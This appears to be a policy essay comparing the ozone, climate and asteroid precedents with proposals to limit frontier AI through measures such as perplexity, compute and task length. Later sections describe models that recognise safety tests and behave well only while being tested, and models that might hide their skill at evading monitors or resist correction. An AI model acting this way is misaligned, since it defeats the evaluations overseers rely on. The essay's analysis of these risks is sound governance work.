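The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, which were to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no limits, and the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted them. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and it took effect only in 2005. Sunstein has argued that, unlike the Montreal Protocol, it would have cost the United States more than the country gained. The countries that stayed in met their limits overall, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry, but China's emissions more than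 doubled in the meantime.

After talks on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol failed in Copenhagen in 2009, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's emissions limits. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and submits a new plan every five years, and nobody can penalise it for missing the target. The United States has left the agreement twice. Ten years after Paris, countries at the annual climate talks could not reach a consensus on phasing out fossil fuels, E&E News reported.

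In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme said warming would inevitably pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals. It put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). CO₂ from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* attributes this partly to oil supply disruptions from the conflict in Iran. Adding CO₂ from deforestation and peat fires brings the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

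From January to September 2026, the world was about 1.47°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to the WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). In November, as a strong El Niño added heat from the Pacific, the global average stayed more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level for a full week for the first time (Baddour, *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels*, 2026).

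### Why agreement was not enough

Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, but no government could give up coal and oil as easily. A coal plant also runs for 40 years or more, so building one commits a country to decades of emissions.

Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit goes to people decades later. Economists compare the cost with the benefit by discounting, which reduces the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, preventing $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years is worth $7.6 billion today. At 1.4%, roughly the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, it is worth about $250 billion. Two economists can therefore accept the same climate forecast and disagree more than thirtyfold about how much to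 spend.

Each country also has a reason to let others cut emissions. Suppose that cutting a tonne of CO₂ costs $50 and prevents $150 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 2% of that damage spends $50 to save itself $3, a net loss of $47. If every country cut in proportion to its size, the same country would gain $150 for every $50 it spent. Every country would be better off with a general agreement, but even better off if it alone could ignore it. Economists call this free riding, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty to discourage it.

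Fossil fuel companies worked to keep the public unsure about climate change. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such forecasts were. Oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol although its own technical advisers had written in 1995 that the basic science could not be denied. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says years of weak action by rich countries and obstruction by fossil fuel interests are "directly responsible" for the present situation, according to Eos. The campaign probably did the most damage in the United States. It can't explain why emissions grew fastest in China, where American lobbyists had little influence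 and the government wanted cheap coal power.

Warming of about 0.2°C per decade is too slow to feel, and the weather hides it. Many people also misunderstand how emissions lead to warming. CO₂ builds up in the air like water in a bath, so a cut in emissions only slows the rise. Five years of emissions at current rates add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). When John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most thought that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air could level off while emissions stayed above the rate of removal. Someone who believes this will think it safe to wait until the damage is obvious.

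### What cheap clean energy changed

Most of the prices below come from the International Renewable Energy Agency. TaiyangNews' *IRENA* reports the agency's figures for solar and wind power, and Dardour and Zamora (2026) report its storage figures in the agency's own report. The figure for battery packs, which are used in electric cars and other products, comes from EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

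| Technology | Latest cost | Fall since 2010 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour | 89% | TaiyangNews |
| Onshore wind power | $33 per megawatt-hour | 71% | TaiyangNews |
| Large-scale battery storage | about $140 per kilowatt-hour | about 95% | Dardour and Zamora |
| Battery packs | $117 per kilowatt-hour | 92% | EconoTimes |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant in the same market, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). In very sunny places, solar panels with batteries now supply power day and night for $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026).

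Governments paid for much of this fall in prices before it made commercial sense. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, which German households funded through their bills. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Solar panels have become about a fifth cheaper with each doubling of the total number made, so seven doublings cut the price by almost four fifths. No treaty obliged Germany to offer these subsidies, and they avoided the free-rider problem in one respect, because they made panels cheaper in India as well as in Germany.

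Once clean power was cheap, governments no longer had to ask voters for sacrifices. Utilities could cut emissions by buying the cheapest power plants, and countries that import oil and gas gained some protection from wars and embargoes. Manufacturers of solar panels and batteries also began lobbying for faster change. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China.

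Emissions growth slowed decades after scientific agreement but soon after the substitutes became affordable. This order matters for the five conditions because it suggests that a good substitute can do more than another decade of scientific agreement.

### The reply to the pessimists

Emissions are higher than in 1992, but defenders of climate policy say that pessimists use the wrong measure, because emissions would be higher still without the policies. In 2015 the research project Climate Action Tracker estimated that existing policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2021 its estimate had fallen to 2.7°C, according to its *Historical Progress*. This 0.9°C drop is large, since each tenth of a degree affects how many people face deadly heat and crop failure.

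Growth in total CO₂ emissions also slowed, from 1.7% a year in the decade before 2016 to 0.3% a year in the decade since. Greenhouse gas emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries over the past decade, although they rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others.

It is harder to establish how much credit the Paris Agreement deserves. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* concludes that the agreement "works" and has led to national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. WRI, an American research institute, credits the requirement that countries submit a new plan every five years. But clean energy also got cheaper over the same period, and it is difficult to separate the two causes. In the UN's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, changes in forecasting methods also accounted for 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement in projected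 warming.

The estimate for 2100 then stopped falling and was still 2.7°C in November 2026. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes this to new fossil fuel projects, rising energy demand and governments that have weakened their policies, above all those of the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Solar power and batteries became cheaper during most of those five years, so low prices alone did not keep the estimate falling.

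Weak climate promises and subsidies achieved a good deal, which is a fair answer to anyone who says that governments never act on a distant danger. This record is less reassuring about AI. Climate policy has reduced the expected damage, and partial success is still far better than failure. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, partial success might not be possible.

### Whether AI would repeat the delay

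AI is spreading through the economy as fossil fuels did, and companies that come to depend on it will resist losing it. But AI is easier to limit, at least for now. Limits on emissions have to cover the cars, boilers and power stations that people already use, while a limit on AI could apply only to models more capable than today's, so everyone could keep the tools they have. Developers and investors who are counting on the next generation of models would still fight such a limit.

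The delay between cost and benefit may also be much shorter. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss five years away counts for 78% as much as the same loss today, so even an impatient government should care about a catastrophe that might happen within one or two terms of office. Disagreement among AI experts gives politicians a different reason to wait, since they can tell themselves that the danger may not be real.

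Free riding would be weaker in AI than in climate policy, but rivalry would be stronger. If the United States limited its own frontier developers, Americans would immediately be safer from the most advanced models, whereas an American cut in emissions mostly benefits foreigners. But having much better AI might give a country power over its neighbours, which burning more coal does not. One country's refusal to cooperate could also do more harm, because a single developer that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint useless. By comparison, the UN calculates that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement cancels about 0.1°C of progress, which leaves most of the other countries' work intact.

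It also helps that there are few frontier developers, whereas climate policy has to change what billions of people buy and burn. Many of those developers' leaders say openly that their product could be catastrophic, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No oil company did anything comparable in the 1980s. The warnings make it harder for developers to deny the danger later and give legislators a reason to listen. But they haven't stopped the industry from opposing particular laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to a Californian safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and in 2025 investors and OpenAI's president backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. A company can lobby against a rule that would slow it down and still be sincere in its warnings, though some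 listeners take them for advertising.

The speed of AI progress is the biggest obstacle to controlling it by treaty. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to go from adoption to legal force. Seven years before the end of 2026, OpenAI's best public language model was GPT-2, which struggled to keep a story consistent for a page. A treaty written for one year's models could be out of date before it took effect. AI capability also accumulates, as CO₂ does. Halting the largest training runs would leave the chips, published methods and open-weight models in place, and a later government could resume from there.

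Germany's solar subsidies suggest one way to shorten the delay. A government could pay for research on safer AI without waiting for other countries, and developers everywhere could use the results. But utilities bought solar panels because the panels provided the same electricity for less money. Unless they are forced to, developers will adopt a safer training method only if the resulting models are about as capable and don't cost much more.

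Climate change has also brought decades of floods, fires and heatwaves, which built public support for action, although the action came late. Misuse of AI might follow a similar course, with fraud and cyberattacks getting worse over several years and governments responding to each wave. Loss of control might not follow this course, because misaligned systems could cause only minor trouble, which people would get used to, until one was capable enough to resist correction. Until then, voters would have little visible damage to react to, and governments would have to act on researchers' tests of the models.

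## Whether the danger from AI can be measured

Instruments in Antarctica measured ozone loss, tests on children's teeth measured nuclear fallout, and the public saw the figures from both. A binding limit on AI would also need a number, or something close to one, because a law has to specify which models it covers.

Some researchers think a suitable measure already exists. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Sceptics reply that perplexity, like most numbers AI researchers publish, measures what a model can do, and that nobody knows how to estimate from this the harm the model might cause.

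### What made the older numbers useful

An ozone reading of 200 Dobson units would have meant little without the earlier ones of about 300, which gave scientists a baseline.

Scientists could also estimate roughly how ozone loss would harm people. Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, and a UN panel estimated in the early 1990s that a lasting 10% loss would cause about 26% more cases of the common skin cancers. The link to harm was less certain for strontium-90, as the dispute over small doses showed.

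Others could check the readings without permission, as NASA did for ozone and rival governments did for fallout. The readings were also hard to manipulate, since no chemical company could make the ozone over Antarctica look thicker than it was. Most statistics about human performance are easier to manipulate. Once people are rewarded for a high exam score, they find ways to raise the score without learning more, which economists call Goodhart's law.

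The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of ozone-depleting chemicals rather than setting limits in Dobson units. It weighted each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Negotiators could therefore limit a cause that factories controlled and rely on chemists to link production to ozone loss.

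Astronomers have gone further and built the harm into the number itself. The Torino Scale rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining its chance of hitting the Earth with the energy of the impact. 2024 YR4 reached 3 in early 2025. Specialists use the Palermo Scale, which compares an asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others:

Palermo value = log₁₀ (P ÷ (f × T))

Here P is the chance that this asteroid hits, f is the yearly chance of an impact at least as powerful from any asteroid, and T is the number of years until the possible impact. At its peak, 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting in 7.8 years with the energy of about 8 megatons of TNT. The chance of an impact at least that powerful from any asteroid is about 0.57% a year, or 4.4% over 7.8 years. Dividing 3.1 by 4.4 gives 0.7, and the logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.15, so the asteroid was slightly less threatening than the background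 risk over the same period.

Nobody can calculate a Palermo value for an AI model, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the background frequency, f, and no equation of motion from which to calculate the probability, P.

### Test scores and task lengths

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the history of one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating.

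Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one index that it can extend with harder tests. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index can rank models, but it has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not matter as much as a rise from 130 to 140. Neither rise has a known relation to injury.

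METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post from that year, objects that METR's long tasks also require more specialised knowledge than its short ones, so the result reflects expertise as well as endurance.

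The time horizon is also reaching the limit of what it can measure. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. For each new task that takes a week, METR has to pay experts for a week of work to establish how long people need. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

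### Compute and the share of research done by AI

Of the possible measures of AI danger, compute is the closest to a physical quantity. Inspectors can count chips, and California's SB 53 already applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

That threshold is already too high for its purpose. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

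A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because a developer could reach it with a tenth as many chips, and smaller sites are easier to hide. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure looked like "really bad news" for agreements that depend on watching large clusters of chips. Another user replied that, because of the word "most", the strongest models could still have used more.

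The share of AI research done by AI comes closer to measuring what people fear, because systems that improve their successors could advance faster than people can check them. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings from the company's own models.

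The share of research work that AI does can also be a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Suppose AI does 26% of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the rest. Research then takes 74% of the original time, so it goes 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come at the end, after years of the share rising with little visible effect.

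METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one good look outsiders have had at how much AI is speeding up an AI company's research. The evaluators had unusual access to the company and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic but much worse than being able to take their own measurements, as scientists can by sampling the air.

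### Counting incidents

Counts of AI incidents measure harm. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 reported incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from more dangerous systems, since more people were using AI and more journalists were looking for its failures. Road safety officials divide deaths by miles driven, but incident databases have no comparable measure of AI use. They also count a fake video and a serious cyberattack as one incident each.

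Better reporting could make these counts a fair indicator of misuse, which may well grow gradually. They would be a poor guide to loss of control, just as the very low death toll from asteroids was a poor guide to the danger they posed when Congress decided to search for them.

### OpenAI's "critical" level

Several frontier developers have defined danger thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two, "high" and "critical". In its April 2025 version, a model is critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in that version that it would halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

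In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out having reached the critical level of cyber capability. It kept developing stronger models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Companies had used the same wording before, at lower levels. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Caution is sensible when there is doubt, and aviation regulators do much the same when a manufacturer can't prove that a part is safe. But "cannot rule out" is a very weak measurement, because it would be true both of a model far beyond the threshold and of a harmless one whose abilities exceeded what the company's tests could measure.

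These thresholds at least describe something dangerous, which test scores and compute do not. But the developer defines the thresholds, runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### How perplexity works

Developers begin by pretraining a model, which means having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. They score it on text it has not seen by recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

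perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. Lower values mean better predictions.

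Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training a better predictor and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence. He published figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company stands. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely next tokens.

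OpenAI's proposal for limits includes an agreement among developers on levels of perplexity and other measurements that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is useful for this because it is a single number that developers already calculate and, unlike compute, it falls when their algorithms improve.

### What the curve means

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

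This could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but there is a less dramatic explanation. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. In that case the steep line would be a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the line's shape comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that other measures of capability have not accelerated as much.

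Scientists could settle their dispute over the ozone hole by flying into it, but here the evidence is inside OpenAI.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the data and adds Anthropic's own curve, but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores everything developers do after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems, and this can make it much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

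Kaplan shows this with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

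He also worries about how developers would respond to such a limit. They could use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the delay finding better training methods, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a short commentary on the exchange.

A perplexity limit would slow AI progress by an uncertain amount. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity, and found that these models still improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

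Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1/64. If one developer divides the sentence into three tokens and the other into six, the first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, treats this as a serious obstacle. It seems fixable, since an auditor could test every model on the same text and average over characters instead of tokens.

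Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

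Larsen and his co-authors, who work on AI forecasting, would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable outsider enforced it. They worry more that developers would accumulate better algorithms without using them, and that capability could then jump if someone leaked the algorithms or governments lifted the limit. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too.

Kaplan would replace the single number with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. These measurements would cover much more of the danger, but they would give the parties to any agreement more to argue about, and two of the three don't yet have an accepted scale.

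### Capability, danger and models that recognise a test

A model's capability limits how much harm it could do, but the likely harm also depends on what the model tries to do, who can use it and how well other people are protected. O'Shei points out that perplexity doesn't show what an AI agent will do once someone gives it access to real accounts. Two equally capable models could have the same perplexity and the same time horizon even if only one was misaligned.

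Researchers test whether models misbehave by putting them in situations where they could, such as a simulated company with an unguarded password. This works only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since that study.

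Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model fails a safety test 80% of the time, and that a safe one always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 17%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well when it does. It then fails only 8% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 48%, which is almost no reassurance. A failure would still show that the model is misaligned.

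Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in emissions tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected a test and cleaned the exhaust only while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during ordinary use, though by then a dangerous one may already be doing harm.

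A model that concealed its skill at evading monitors would appear safer than it is on Kaplan's test of that skill. Perplexity is less vulnerable to such concealment because it measures how well a raw model predicts text rather than how the model behaves.

### Limits that rest on proxies

Supporters of a perplexity limit can accept most of this and point out that many good laws rest on proxies. Speed limits save lives because speed is easy to check and related to harm, even though a good driver may be safe well above the limit and a drunk driver may be dangerous well below it. The Montreal Protocol's production limits were also a proxy.

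For both road speed and ozone-depleting chemicals, researchers know how the proxy relates to the harm. A 5% rise in average speed leads to about 20% more fatal crashes, and chemists can calculate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroys. When OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. Without such predictions, a limit of 0.75 on the curve is hard to defend against a company that wants 0.70.

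Governments could set a limit on AI even if they can't yet measure its danger. Britain adopted a speed limit of 20 miles an hour in 1903, decades before anyone had good data on speed and deaths, and later governments changed the number as they learned more. Larsen and his co-authors hope to improve an AI limit in the same way. They also think safety work is so far behind that the exact limit hardly matters at first, because almost any slowdown would help.

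The comparison with speed limits is weakest on enforcement. A police officer can measure a car's speed from the roadside, but only the developer can measure an unreleased model's perplexity, because nobody outside the company has access to the model. A limit on perplexity would therefore need outside auditors with access to unreleased models from the day it took effect, even if the threshold were only a rough guess.

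## What restraint would cost

Even with a limit that auditors could enforce, people would get the benefits of more capable AI later or not at all. In the older cases, the successful remedies cost little compared with the harm that people feared. Opponents of restraint say AI is different because it could cure diseases and make whole countries richer, so a year's delay might mean lost lives as well as lost money. Supporters reply that even a delay with large losses is worthwhile if it removes a small chance of human extinction. Economists have begun to quantify both claims.

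### Two treaties and their price tags

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argued that national costs and benefits largely explain why the United States pushed for the ozone treaty and refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He relied on these estimates:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit to the United States with the treaty | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
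| Benefit if the United States acted alone | $1,373 billion | none |
| Year of the dollars | 1985 | 1990 |
| Who made the estimate | US Environmental Protection Agency | the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer |

The agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 and thought halving CFC production would prevent nearly all of them. By its estimates, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had made any cuts.

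Sunstein's best evidence that such calculations mattered comes from 1987, when the Reagan administration was split over strict CFC controls. The budget office was sceptical and the environmental agency was in favour. The president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, and a senior participant later called its study a major break. Britain's behaviour is also consistent with self-interest. Its government resisted CFC controls that threatened the exports of Imperial Chemical Industries, and it accepted a Kyoto target after the country's emissions had already fallen more than halfway to it.

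The explanation is weaker for Kyoto, because American officials never agreed on what the treaty would cost. The $325 billion figure was not official. In *Testimony of Dr. Janet Yellen*, Yellen (1998) spoke for the Clinton administration as head of the Council of Economic Advisers and put the cost at $7 to $12 billion a year, provided that developing countries took part and countries could trade emission permits freely. She declined to put a price on the benefits and called the treaty a form of "planet insurance".

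The Energy Information Administration (1998), the Energy Department's statistical agency, expected electricity prices to rise by 20% to 86%, depending on how much of the emissions cut Americans made at home. In the harshest case, national output in 2010 would have been about $397 billion lower. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report On the Impact of Kyoto* used this forecast against the treaty. Lost output differs slightly from Yellen's measure of cost, but that hardly explains why the two estimates are more than thirtyfold apart.

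Daniel Magraw, a government official for much of that period, rejects Sunstein's account of Kyoto in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He recalls no commonly accepted estimate that strongly influenced policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and the need for a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign, Bush reportedly said it "wouldn't be cool".

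In their Kyoto figures, Nordhaus and Boyer converted a small chance of enormous losses into a much smaller certain loss. Orszag and Dinan (2008), two economists at the Congressional Budget Office, thought this missed a main reason for cutting emissions. Their *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* proposed treating the cuts as insurance, for which people willingly pay more than they expect to get back. This objection matters even more for AI, because the risk of catastrophe is most of the case for restraint.

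### What the older remedies cost

American consumer prices are now about 3.1 times their 1985 level and twice their 1999 level, which gives these rough costs in today's money:

| Remedy | Original figure | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol of 1987, United States only | $21 billion (1985 dollars) | $65 billion |
| Y2K repairs, United States only | $100 billion (1999 dollars) | $200 billion |
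| DART, the asteroid deflection test | a little over $300 million | $0.4 billion |

The CFC figure is a forecast for the original 50% cut, and critics expected the full phase-out to cost much more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* estimated the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years. The treaty's ratio of benefits to costs is also lower for the world as a whole. Sunstein's rough worldwide estimate, which runs only to 2060, is about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs, or about five to one.

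*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) later compared the American forecasts with market prices. The 1986 forecasts had substantially overestimated the cost of limiting the two main CFCs, but those from 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, appear to have been too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) checked 25 environmental and workplace rules and found that forecasters had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of six. Costs were often lower than forecast because the rule had reduced pollution by less than planned, so the forecasters had probably overestimated its benefits too. This is a reason for some skepticism about both AI companies' warnings of ruinous rules and the benefits regulators promise.

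### What the AI boom has produced so far

Five American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would spend as much in about four months as all three remedies in the table cost. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that their capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026. He estimates that American data centres finished or under construction by 2032 will require $10.3 trillion in investment from 2025 onwards. That is about 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than the railroads or the highways took when they were built.

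This spending has done surprisingly little for the American economy. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimated its effect using the Federal Reserve's economic model. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds that construction and equipment have raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. People have also spent more because of the accompanying rise in share prices, which brings the total to about 0.6%. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is about $190 billion, or $550 per American.

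Furman expects a bust to take away about as much as the boom has added, but faster. The consultancy Capital Economics thinks a retreat from AI investment would probably slow American growth without causing a recession, as long as demand for AI services holds up. It expects countries that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, to suffer more (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026).

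Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to make workers more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds small effects so far and attributes the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the opposing view that AI is contributing to the rise. On this view, companies first lose output while they reorganise around a new technology, and AI users are now starting to see the gains. Furman sees some signs of this but calls them "debatable and not large".

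### Money spent, profits and public benefits

None of these figures is the cost of restraint. What companies have already spent is gone whatever governments decide, and much of what they bought would keep its value. A data centre, for example, could keep running today's models under a limit that applied only to more capable ones. Most of the $10.3 trillion has not been spent, and if developers never spend it, the workers, electricity and equipment it would have paid for can go to other uses.

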